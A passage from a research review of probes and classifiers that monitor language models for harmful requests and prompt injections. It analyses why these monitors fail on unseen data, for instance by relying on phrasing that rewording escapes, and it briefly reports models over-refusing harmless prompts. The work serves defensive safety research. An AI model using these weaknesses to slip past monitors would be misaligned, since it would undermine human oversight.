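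### Seven corrections that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its data sources, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Correction | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Penalise features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Delete the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight datasets by the inverse of their size | −1.0 |
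| Weight datasets by the inverse square root of their size | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless samples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Delete the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

He did not tune them exhaustively, and the first varied between runs. Deleting the dataset directions is the most informative case, because deleting 16 random directions lowered performance by only 0.02 points. The dataset directions also made up 9.2% of the safety probe's weight vector by length, compared with 0.4% expected by chance, which is consistent with the overlap with signs of danger noted earlier.

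The reweighting methods were unlikely to work. Changing the weight of a dataset that contains only malicious examples doesn't add any harmless ones, so its format still predicts the label perfectly. To prevent this, the training data would need harmless examples in the same format, which work like the hard negatives in the toy detector.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that a standard probe for AI agents had a median AUC of 0.99 in the usual evaluation, but only 0.87 when the test compared each attacked conversation with a clean version of the same conversation. Adding matched harmless conversations to the training data raised the AUC on this second test to 0.98. These figures come from applications that also appeared in training, so they show that matched examples remove a shortcut, but not that the probe will work in an unfamiliar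 application.

### Leaving out a whole attack category

Fomin also left out entire categories. The table compares this with leaving out single datasets, again on Llama. For the harmless category, accuracy is the share of samples the probe did not flag.

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
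| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless datasets | 94.2% | 90.5% |

These categories are types of attack, not hazards. A direct request might ask outright how to make botulinum toxin, while one jailbreak in the benchmark puts the same question inside a story about two bots. When Fomin removed the direct requests from the training data, the harmful goals in the jailbreaks stayed. The training data therefore still covered many of the hazards, but the probe missed more than half of the direct requests.

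This is the reverse of the usual worry that a detector trained on plain requests will miss disguised ones. Direct requests make up about 2% of the benchmark's malicious samples, and most of the rest try to manipulate a model or an agent. A probe trained on those attempts may mainly detect manipulation, which direct requests don't contain.

The stable results for jailbreaks and injections are weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem. Leaving a whole category out of training lowers accuracy a lot only if training on some of its datasets had improved accuracy on the others. The two datasets of direct requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, lie close together in activation space, so each is useful training for the other. The injection datasets differ far more from one another. Accuracy on LLMail, a set of email injections, even rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also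 left out of training.

Category averages also hide large differences between datasets in the same category. With one dataset left out at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of direct harmful requests. For indirect injections, it caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, while its accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1%. Fomin attributes much of this variation to format, style and structure. Leaving out part of a benchmark seems to be a much easier test than leaving out all of it. In *The Model's Tell* (2026), a probe that reads the probability the language model assigns to an added sentence reached an AUC of 0.97 on parts of BIPIA left out of its training, after training on the others.

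Detection also depends on where the probe reads activations. Fomin normally read them at the end of the user's message. Reading them just before the model's reply raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%. Mishra and colleagues found that activations just before the reply largely follow the model's own decision whether to refuse. That would explain both changes if Llama would refuse many plain harmful requests but not an instruction buried in an email. A probe that detects the model's decision to refuse adds less protection, because it tends to miss the harmful requests that the model would answer.

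### Ranking requests and setting a threshold

A probe can rank requests well on a new dataset and still have a low detection rate. The 42.8% on HarmBench counts only requests that score above a fixed threshold of 0.5. If a probe gave every HarmBench request a score of 0.3 and every harmless request 0.1, it would rank them perfectly but miss every harmful request at that threshold. The best threshold in Fomin's tests ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

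An operator can fix this kind of failure by using a few hundred labelled examples from the new source to reset the probe's threshold. No such examples exist yet for an unseen hazard, so the probe has to work at the old threshold.

### A prototype rule on the same activations

Fomin compared his probe with a rule similar to the prototype detectors described earlier. The rule stores the average activation for malicious samples and the average for harmless ones, then assigns each new sample to the nearer average. It measures nearness by Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where samples vary little. On datasets left out of training, the rule was right 76.0% of the time and the probe 81.8%.

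The rule did slightly better than the probe on AdvBench (94.4% against 90.8%) but far worse on email injections in LLMail (34.0% against 71.4%). Only a sentence or two of an injected email is malicious, so its average position may lie near that of harmless email. A probe can give weight to the few directions that reveal the hidden instruction.

Some of the overall difference comes from the threshold. By the published figures, the prototype rule flags about 3% of samples in the wholly harmless datasets, while the probe flags 6.8%. Qiu and Li's prototypes also raised fewer false alarms than their classifier but missed more attacks. Contrastive prototypes might do better than Fomin's, because contrastive training moves the embeddings so that distance separates the classes. Fomin's rule also used a single prototype for all malicious samples, on topics as different as passwords and poisons, while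 Qiu and Li used between four and twelve.

### How many flags would be correct

The probe was tested on each dataset after training without it. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 69.7% of direct harmful requests (the table of categories gives 71.1%) and flagged 6.8% of samples from the wholly harmless datasets. If 100 messages in 100,000 were harmful, the probe would catch about 70 of them and raise about 6,800 false alarms among the other 99,900, so roughly one flag in a hundred would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for two stricter thresholds and for Llama Guard.

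| Detector | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 70 | 6,793 | 1.0% |
| Probe, threshold 0.9 | 65 | 3,696 | 1.7% |
| Probe, set to flag 0.4% of harmless samples | 46 | 400 | 10.3% |
| Llama Guard | 97 | 2,997 | 3.1% |

Llama Guard does well here because Meta trained it specifically on conversational harm, so its result is weak evidence about unseen hazards. None of these detectors could reasonably block messages by itself. As a first filter, though, the probe at its default threshold would send only about 7% of the traffic to a slower check, including 70 of the 100 harmful messages.

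The number of false alarms depends heavily on the type of harmless traffic. The default threshold would produce about 400 false alarms if that traffic resembled Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, and over 17,000 if it resembled the Enron emails.

Harmless messages about dangerous subjects are even harder to classify. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), Google's safety classifier ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1% when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same subject, such as deploying malware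 and analysing it after an attack. Some probes that ranked their original data well ranked these pairs much worse, and errors persisted after the threshold was reset. A monitor for a security company or a medical service could therefore perform much worse than the figures in the table.

### Leaving out a hazard topic

The most direct test would be to leave a whole hazard, such as fraud, out of a probe's training data, but this seems to be rare. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 either keep the same hazards and change the source of the data, or leave out a hazard but fine-tune a whole model instead of training a probe.

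In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 topics, including employment scams, weapons and racial hate, using ten harmful questions on the topic and ten ordinary instructions. Average accuracy was 90% on held-out data of the same kind. They then combined the probes by taking the highest of the 55 scores, and tested this on 100 HarmBench requests and 100 school mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell to 65%, even though mathematics problems should be easy to distinguish from harmful requests. Probes on the middle layers did better than this average, while those on the earliest and latest layers missed many harmful requests.

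This changes the source of the data, but the 55 topics probably cover most of HarmBench's hazards. Shah and colleagues looked at which words their probes scored highest in a separate collection of text. The weapons probe's top ten included "terrorism" and "security", but also "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". The data-theft probe also gave high scores to the same two place names. With ten examples per topic, the probes may have learned some general difference between the two collections. A test of unseen hazards could train on 54 of these topics and test on the remaining one, with harmless questions in the same style for comparison.

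In the test described earlier, Islam and Surdeanu removed hazard topics from the training data of a small fine-tuned encoder rather than an activation probe. Their detector also marks the words that make a prompt unsafe, and those results hint at why its score fell so much for copyright. Even with copyright examples in training, its score for marking the right words was 47.7 out of 100, the lowest of the 14 categories. A request to reproduce a book may contain no word that looks dangerous, so a detector trained on other harms has little to recognise.

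In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) fine-tuned a language model on conversations labelled for whether the user sought help with a cyberattack. Although the prompt asked only about cyberattacks, the model also began to answer "yes" to conversations about chemical harm and misinformation. Martin and Roger count this as a failure to follow the prompt, but it is encouraging for catching unseen hazards, since training on one hazard produced something closer to a general harm detector. The experiment measured how the model's confidence shifted, not how many chemical requests it would catch at a given false-positive rate. Further training on ordinary instructions largely removed the effect.

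*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests why probes might transfer only partly between hazards. It studies 11 harm categories in three models and splits the activations for each category into a component shared with other harms and a remainder specific to that category. Some of the remainders also carry information about harm. A probe trained on fraud could use either part, but only the shared component would help much with a different hazard.

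Developers of working probes do not appear to rely on such transfer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe for cyberattacks that its developers hope to extend to biological weapons. They expect each category of harm to need suitable training data, a clear policy and a separate evaluation. They are judging what a dependable monitor requires, and could reach the same view even if the cyber probe already caught some biological requests.

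## Experiments that change the wording and keep the hazard, or the reverse

It is hard to tell why a probe fails on a new dataset, because datasets usually differ in several ways at once. Editing individual sentences gives a cleaner test. An experimenter can reword a harmful request, or replace the harmful part with something innocent and keep the rest of the wording. Harm and its usual wording occur together in the training data, as in the toy detector, and each edit separates them. The probe's score should fall only after the second edit if it tracks harm, and only after the first if it tracks wording.

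### Bread in place of bombs

*False Sense of Security* relies mainly on edits that change the hazard and keep the wording. The researchers trained probes on seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones using the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt. With ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful set and Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, as the harmless one, the probe on Llama 3.1 70B caught 0.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% of AdvBench, two harmful sets it wasn't trained on. The best probe for any model and training set caught 43% of AdvBench.

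The researchers suspected that the probes had learned wording, so they first tried a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On familiar datasets it did nearly as well as the probes, with 84% to 100% accuracy, usually above 95%. As in Wu and Wei's tests, vocabulary was enough to sort the data, though a probe could reach the same accuracy without relying on vocabulary.

They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe on Gemma 3 4B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, got only 24.4% of the cleaned AdvBench sentences right and flagged the rest as malicious. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, accuracy on cleaned sentences ranged from 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench sentences,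 changing their structure but keeping their harmless meaning, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

The researchers conclude that the probes learned phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The table groups their results by meaning and wording, and shows the share of AdvBench and HarmBench sentences the probes flagged when Alpaca was the harmless training set.

| Meaning | Original sentence structure | Paraphrased |
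|---|---|---|
| Harmful | nearly all | not tested |
| Harmless | 64–79% | 0–17% |

GPT-4o paraphrased only the cleaned sentences, not the harmful originals, so the cell for reworded harmful requests is empty. Filling it would have shown whether rewording alone defeats the probes, and if it did, the case for reliance on phrasing would be much stronger. The 100% score on the cleaned paraphrases doesn't settle this, because a probe that treats every unfamiliar style as harmless would get the same score. That is a realistic possibility, given how many harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets these probes let through.

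Many of the cleaned sentences were probably also near-copies of training examples. The HarmBench percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests that the test used all 200 prompts rather than only the 40 in a one-fifth test split. If so, most cleaned sentences differed by only a word or two from sentences that the probe had been trained to classify as malicious. A probe with thousands of weights and at most about 800 training examples can easily fit individual sentences. GPT-4o was also instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the original word, such as "book" for "bomb", while preserving the original meaning, so some cleaned sentences may have been strange or still alarming.

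### Questions and commands

A probe that had learned nothing useful should flag harmful and harmless prompts at about the same rate. On unseen datasets, the Llama 70B probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless instructions in Dolly, more than ten times its rate on the harmful prompts in HarmBench or AdvBench. What it had learned made its predictions on these datasets worse than chance.

The probe may have learned to tell questions from commands, though the study does not test this. ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTailsEval, this experiment's two harmful training sets, consist mainly of questions. Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mainly of commands ("Write a guide to..."), and Dolly mixes the two. A probe trained on harmful questions and harmless commands can score almost perfectly by detecting questions. It would then miss harmful commands and flag some of Dolly's harmless questions, which matches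 the observed pattern.

Results from the first layer fit this reading. The model has barely begun to combine words there, so the activations at the end of a prompt contain little besides its last word or punctuation mark. Probes on that layer still separated BeaverTailsEval from Alpaca with 94% to 98% accuracy, much of which could come from whether a prompt ends in a question mark.

The same problem affects the evidence about trigger words. The researchers ran their probes on harmless prompts containing alarming words and found false-positive rates of 40% to 80%. The prompts came from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 harmless prompts of ten types. Some use a word in a harmless sense, like killing time, and others put a violent act in a harmless setting, like a video game. *XSTest* also includes 200 harmful counterparts made through small edits, such as replacing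 "a Python process" with "a person". Röttger and colleagues designed the set to test chatbots, and found that Llama 2 with its original instructions fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts. They call this oversensitivity to particular words lexical overfitting.

Röttger and colleagues wrote every prompt as a question, so a probe that treats questions as harmful would flag "Where can I buy a can of coke?" even if it did not respond to the word "coke". The probe's false-positive rate on ordinary questions, such as when a battle took place, would show whether it responds to the question form or to words like "coke".

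A comparison across studies gives some support to the grammatical explanation. *The Entanglement Wall* drew both its harmful and its harmless training prompts from collections of commands, AdvBench and Alpaca. The resulting probes flagged at most 3 of the 250 harmless XSTest questions, despite the questions' alarming words. The two studies used different layers and thresholds, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Grammar also can't explain why probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca flagged cleaned AdvBench sentences. Those probes must have used some other cue, such as AdvBench's typical openings or memorized sentences.

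### What the activations contain

Even if a probe relies entirely on phrasing, the activations may contain better information that the probe didn't need during training. *False Sense of Security* makes this distinction. When the researchers asked three of the models whether each prompt was harmful, the models were right on 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench, and on at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly. The question included no training examples, so the models could not have learned a training set's quirks from it. But adding the question changes how a model processes the prompt, so the result shows that the models can work out whether a request is harmful, but not that they do so whenever a user sends one.

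David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured how much such a question helps a probe. After the user's message, they added a short instruction telling the model to start its reply by classifying the message, and they took the activations at the end of that instruction. They tested each probe on datasets it wasn't trained on. With the labels "malicious" and "benign", AUC rose by 3.8 points (out of 100) on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, whose probe already had little room to improve. On HarmBench, the Llama probe's AUC rose from 81 to 91.

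The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points, so the gain doesn't depend on attack vocabulary in the instruction. Adding a sentence about the ocean had almost no effect on Llama but gave Gemma 1.3 points. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe measures harmfulness, since a classification instruction is also a pattern that a probe could exploit. The experiment still shows that some failures on new data come from how the probe takes its reading.

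*The Entanglement Wall* gives a more direct answer. It uses 450 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests that are similar in form as well as topic. Probes on five models separated new AdvBench requests from harmless XSTest questions with an AUC of at least 0.996. On the main set of 70 pairs, AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. With thresholds chosen to catch 95% of AdvBench requests, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

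Yet the harmful request scored higher than its harmless twin in 83% to 93% of pairs. The harmful action did raise the score, but the shared topic and form had usually already pushed both requests over the threshold. The same may be true of "How to make a bread", but yes-or-no decisions would not show the difference in scores.

Word-count classifiers trained on the same data had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the original task, almost as good as the probes', but only 0.54 to 0.57 on the pairs, barely better than guessing. The probes did much better on the pairs, so they had learned something beyond vocabulary, which the similar scores on the original task had not shown.

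Probes did better when they were trained on some of the matched pairs and tested on the rest, with an AUC of 0.98 or higher on the three models tested, and 0.93 to 0.98 on two further collections of pairs. This result is less impressive than it looks, because text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs reached 0.87 to 0.96, and on the main set, adding the activations to them gave no measurable improvement. Matching removes some surface correlates, but it can leave or introduce others. For example, legitimate requests might use words like "analyse" or "prevent" more often.

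Two more elaborate probes were trained without matched pairs, on a collection with 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. They separated harmful from harmless requests in the main set with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97. The activations evidently contained a much better signal than the first probes had extracted, and more varied training data helped to find it. With thresholds set on the training collection, these probes caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests but still flagged 13% to 26% of harmless twins.

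### Measuring dependence on an irrelevant attribute

None of this quantifies how much a score depends on wording. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proposes a measure that does and explains why accuracy can't. Let T be 1 if the target concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let N be the same for an irrelevant attribute, which Klein calls a nuisance. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every positive example above every negative one, since the second score is at least 1 for positives and at most 0.5 for negatives. Both therefore have an AUC of 1, but only the second changes when someone edits the nuisance.

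Klein's main measure is

nuisance sensitivity = average change in score when only the nuisance changes / average gap in score between the two target classes

Suppose a probe scores restaurant reviews for good service, and reviews describing good service average 8 while those describing bad service average 2. If rewriting only the sentence about the food raises a review's score by 3, the sensitivity is 3/6, or 0.5, because the edit moved the service score by half the gap between the two averages.

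For each setting, Klein trained 70 standard probes on each of two language models, varying the method and the layer. For the results below, target and nuisance agreed in 90% of training examples. Klein kept only the edits that two other language models both accepted. The table gives the range among probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best.

| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
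|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | Good food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative review | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Swapping neutral words for synonyms typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06, so most of these figures are well above the background level. More accurate probes were less sensitive to the nuisance in some settings and more sensitive in others.

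The first-person result points to the training data as a cause. In ordinary product reviews, people write "I" about equally often whether or not they liked the product. Klein created a correlation between "I" and sentiment by choosing which reviews to train on, and the probes still relied on it more than on negation, which naturally accompanies negative reviews. When target and nuisance were uncorrelated in training, the average shift almost disappeared in three of the four settings. Some of it remained in the restaurant reviews, where the models' representations of food and service overlap. For a safety probe, this suggests that balanced training data would remove much of the dependence on phrasing, but not all of it if the model represents a hazard and its usual phrasing similarly.

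Klein also tested toxicity, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance variable. After training on data in which such mentions usually accompanied toxicity, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. The ranking result doesn't depend on the edits, which were poor in this setting. Swapping the group often changed what the comment claimed, and the checking models rejected most of the edits.

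That ranking is itself a useful check. It uses the AUC computed only on examples where target and nuisance disagree. In the three settings where the usual choice of probe was sensitive to the nuisance, choosing the probe with the best AUC on these examples lowered sensitivity by 0.02 to 0.15, while overall AUC fell by at most 0.012. A safety developer could choose a probe the same way, using plainly worded harmful requests and alarmingly worded harmless ones.

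Klein's measures require someone to name the nuisance first. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found a way to expose shortcuts that nobody has named, which they tested on an image network with 148 kinds of object. For example, they trained a probe to detect horses and collected 50 photographs that it wrongly flagged as containing one. Then they trained a second probe with those false positives labelled as horses. It could detect real horses even though its training photographs contained none. Across all 148 kinds of object, probes trained on false positives were 74% accurate, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

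The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Part of that similarity is expected, because the first probe selected the second one's training images. The 74% is stronger evidence that the features the false positives shared with photographs of horses, perhaps grass and fences, were enough to identify most of those photographs.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then put the objects on random backgrounds, and the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the drop may be because the pasted images look unnatural. Probes based on the difference between class averages also hardly improved with more training data. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach barely changes the average. Prototype detectors also use averages, so a few hard examples may barely improve them unless training changes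 the embeddings too.

The same procedure would work for text. A developer could collect a safety probe's false alarms, train a second probe to detect them, and test the second probe on harmful requests. If it did nearly as well as the original, much of the original's accuracy would come from features that also appear in harmless text.

### When vocabulary is part of the hazard

For some harms, vocabulary is part of what makes the text harmful, rather than a distraction as in the cases so far. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced how a small Gemma model produces the activations that a toxicity probe responds to. They replaced part of each layer with a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once, and tracked how these features contributed to the probe's score.

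Two features in the first layer carried most of the predictive signal. One responds to insults about people's mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. Each appeared in roughly half the prompts, and the presence of either shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points. This evidence is statistical. A causal test deleted these two lexical features along with the rest of a group of about 190 that fed the probe but not the model's next word. The average score fell from 103 to 41, but the test doesn't show how much of that drop came from the two features.

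The training data explain much of this result. The probe learned from pairs of sentences, one toxic and one rewritten to be inoffensive. The pairs control for topic but not for wording, because the most direct way to make a rude sentence inoffensive is to replace the rude words. Palit and colleagues argue that the shared topic isolates the intent to harm, but the probe also learned the difference in wording.

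Whether relying on vocabulary counts as a shortcut depends on the harm. A reasonable test is whether changing the words alone would remove the danger. Changing "you're an idiot" to "I think you're wrong" removes most of the insult, so vocabulary is a fair part of that concept. But a request for a fraudulent letter is just as dangerous without the word "fraud". Even for insults, vocabulary can mislead, since a harassment report may quote a slur without insulting anyone.

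This also separates the two patterns in the bomb example. A probe that relies on "how to make" is wrong because the phrase is incidental. The word "bomb" names the danger, so relying on it is a mistake only in other contexts, such as a question about a film that bombed. Even a legitimate cue may be missing from a new hazard, as malice is from the teenager's question.

### A four-cell test for one hazard

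A better test would fill all four cells, including the one *False Sense of Security* left empty. The table fills them for charity fraud, with invented scores for two detectors. All four requests are commands that begin with "Write", so a detector can't separate them by grammar.

| Request | Meaning | Wording | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a scam email that tricks people into paying a fake charity. | harmful | typical | 0.9 | 0.9 |
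| Write a warm note asking neighbours to support a children's hospice. There isn't one, and I'll keep the money. | harmful | ordinary | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Write a warning about scam emails that trick people into paying a fake charity. | harmless | typical | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Write a warm note asking neighbours to support the children's hospice where I volunteer. | harmless | ordinary | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An ordinary dataset contains mostly the first and last kinds of request, which both detectors separate perfectly. The middle two rows show how the detectors differ. The effect of harm is the average difference in score between harmful and harmless requests with the same type of wording. For detector A, this is the average of 0.9 − 0.6 and 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.35. The effect of wording is the average of 0.9 − 0.5 and 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.45, so wording affects detector A's score more than harm does. For detector B,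 the effects are 0.65 for harm and 0.15 for wording. With a threshold of 0.55, detector A flags the warning and misses the fake hospice, while detector B classifies all four requests correctly.

A real test would need perhaps a hundred requests per cell, from several writers so that no one's style identifies a cell. To make fraud an unseen hazard, the developer would leave it out of both training and threshold-setting. The detector might then not associate the word "scam" with harm, so the requests with typical wording should also include phrases from the remaining harmful examples, such as "without getting caught". To check the wording, the developer can train a word-count classifier on the same data. It should give higher scores to the requests with typical wording but be unable to tell harmful from harmless requests within either type.

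Running the test on the encoder before and after contrastive training would show whether that training increased the effect of harm, the effect of wording, or both. The result could differ for eating disorders or copyright, so each hazard needs its own four cells.

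## Evidence that language models hold a general representation of harm

Many probes respond to phrasing rather than harm, but a better detector might be possible if the language model already represents harm in a general way. A probe trained on fraud and weapons could then use a feature that also applies to eating disorders. If the model instead represents each kind of harm separately, changing the probe or the training loss will do little to extend a fraud detector to an unrelated hazard.

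Probe accuracy is weak evidence here because it only measures correlation. A probe can use any information in the activations, including information that may not affect how the model treats a request, such as whether the request ends in a question mark. An intervention changes part of the model and measures the effect on its behaviour. If disabling the part that produces malware also stops the model from writing hate speech, the two probably depend on something in common, as long as the model can still write harmless text normally.

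### Removing the weights behind one kind of harm

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, intervened on models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They started with harmful requests and the answers that a model gave after they had disabled its refusals. For each weight w, they computed

score(w) = w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

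where the loss is lower when the model assigns the harmful answer a higher probability. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −score(w). If w is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1. A negative score therefore marks a weight that helps to produce the harmful answer.

They took the weights with the most negative scores, excluded any that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero. This removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. To check that the model wasn't just refusing more often, they also tested it with refusals disabled and the first words of a harmful answer already supplied. Under this attack, the harmfulness of Llama 3.1 8B's answers fell by 82% with a loss of at most five points of accuracy on trivia questions, and by 97% with a loss of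 at most ten.

To test generality, the researchers chose weights using one category of harm, removed them, and tested the model on another category. When they chose weights using malware requests and tested on privacy violations, for example, they excluded requests that belonged to both categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data. The test prompts also came from a different dataset. Across malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violations and adult content, removing the weights for one category substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others.

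Several controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmful answers or on ordinary tasks. When Orgad and colleagues used the same method to target factual knowledge, trivia accuracy and harmful output fell together, so the method doesn't isolate every capability it targets. The weights for malware and physical harm also overlapped substantially, while those for harmful answers and trivia answers hardly overlapped. Harmless how-to guides would be a stricter comparison than trivia, because trivia answers look nothing like instructions for a crime.

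### Does the mechanism cover harm or refused topics?

The shared mechanism seems to depend on the model's own safety training. The table shows how much the method could reduce harmful answers without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten points, again with refusals disabled. OLMo 3 appears twice because its successive training stages can be tested separately.

| Model | Reduction in harmfulness |
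|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no explicit safety training | 40% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after training on example answers | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after training on preferred and rejected answers | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 97% |

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that further training of any kind might explain part of the difference. Even if safety training produces the mechanism, the mechanism may cover only what that training taught the model to refuse, not harm in general. All five test categories are standard targets of refusal training, so the results provide little evidence about hazards that the model's developers never considered.

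Side effects on harmless requests support the same conclusion. After the removal, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those for insider trading strategies, so the removal apparently affected related topics too.

The mechanism also doesn't cover everything people would call harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad advice, such as dangerous medical recommendations, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Removing weights associated with one kind of bad advice before fine-tuning often reduced the misbehaviour caused by another kind, but removing the weights for harmful answers did not reduce it. Complying with harmful requests and misbehaving in response to innocent ones therefore seem to depend on different weights.

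### Producing harm and recognising it

A language model could use one mechanism to write every kind of harmful answer but a different mechanism to recognise each kind of harmful request. A detector that reads requests needs the ability to recognise harmful ones.

Orgad and colleagues asked models to judge whether requests were harmful, using both harmful requests and harmless counterparts, and to explain the harm. Models without the weights for generating harmful answers could still do both fairly well. At first they often refused even to discuss the request, so the researchers had to supply the opening words of a reply. The researchers also selected a set of weights for each of four abilities, which were generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harm. Any two sets shared at most 3.3% of their weights.

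In Qwen 2.5 14B, the researchers could impair the model's ability to detect harm and leave its other abilities largely intact. In Llama 3.1 8B, trivia accuracy and the coherence of the text declined along with detection, which suggests that Llama recognises harm through its general understanding of language. This is encouraging for generalisation, because that understanding covers eating disorders as well as fraud, but it may not contain one compact signal that a probe can detect.

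The cross-category results are therefore indirect evidence for a detector of harmful requests. A more relevant experiment would use malware requests to identify the weights involved in detection, remove those weights, and check whether the model could still recognise hate speech. The shared mechanism for producing harm might be more useful for a monitor that reads activations while the model writes its reply.

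### Regions that change with the data

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It examines methods for finding a "safety region", a set of weights that supposedly controls a model's safe behaviour. If such a region exists, a method should find roughly the same one whichever harmful prompts it uses.

They applied each method to ten datasets that mix many harms and measured how much the ten resulting regions overlap. Overlap is the number of weights found in all ten regions divided by the number found in at least one. They then removed the weights that also matter for ordinary tasks and measured the overlap again. The ranges cover several models and settings.

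| Method | Unit selected | Overlap | Overlap without ordinary-task weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | rows or columns of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | weights added by fine-tuning | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Overlap among all ten regions is a strict measure, because a weight missing from just one region lowers it. When SNIP selected the top 1% of weights in Llama 2 7B, the overlap was 0.29. Ten random selections of that size would have almost no overlap, so the regions have something in common, but they are far from identical.

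Nine of the ten datasets came from the same collection. For SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, adding the dataset from a different source last lowered the overlap by 24%, compared with 3% when one of the nine was added last. A region found with one collection may therefore partly reflect that collection's style.

Li and colleagues also built datasets that each contain one kind of harm. They used five categories for SNIP and Wanda, including cybercrime, drugs and human trafficking, and twelve for SafeNeuron. The overlap between pairs of regions varied more than with mixed datasets. For SNIP and Wanda, categories with more similar meanings tended to have more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. Because five categories make only ten pairs, some of the lower correlations could be due to chance. For SafeNeuron, the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda results are consistent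 with the earlier circuit-breaker experiment, in which protection carried over best to closely related harms.

These findings conflict less with the cross-category experiment than they seem to. Li and colleagues used SNIP and Wanda to score weights by their contribution to refusals, while Orgad's team scored them by their contribution to harmful answers. A model could have a shared mechanism for producing harmful answers and a more scattered one for refusing.

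Overlap is also weak evidence about function, since two sets of weights can do similar work without sharing any members. In one control, Orgad and colleagues kept the top-ranked weights and removed an equal number of the next-ranked ones. The two sets had no weights in common, but removing the second also reduced harmful answers, by a smaller amount than removing the first. Low overlap therefore rules out a well-defined region that a developer could freeze, but the model may still have a general representation of harm spread over many weights.

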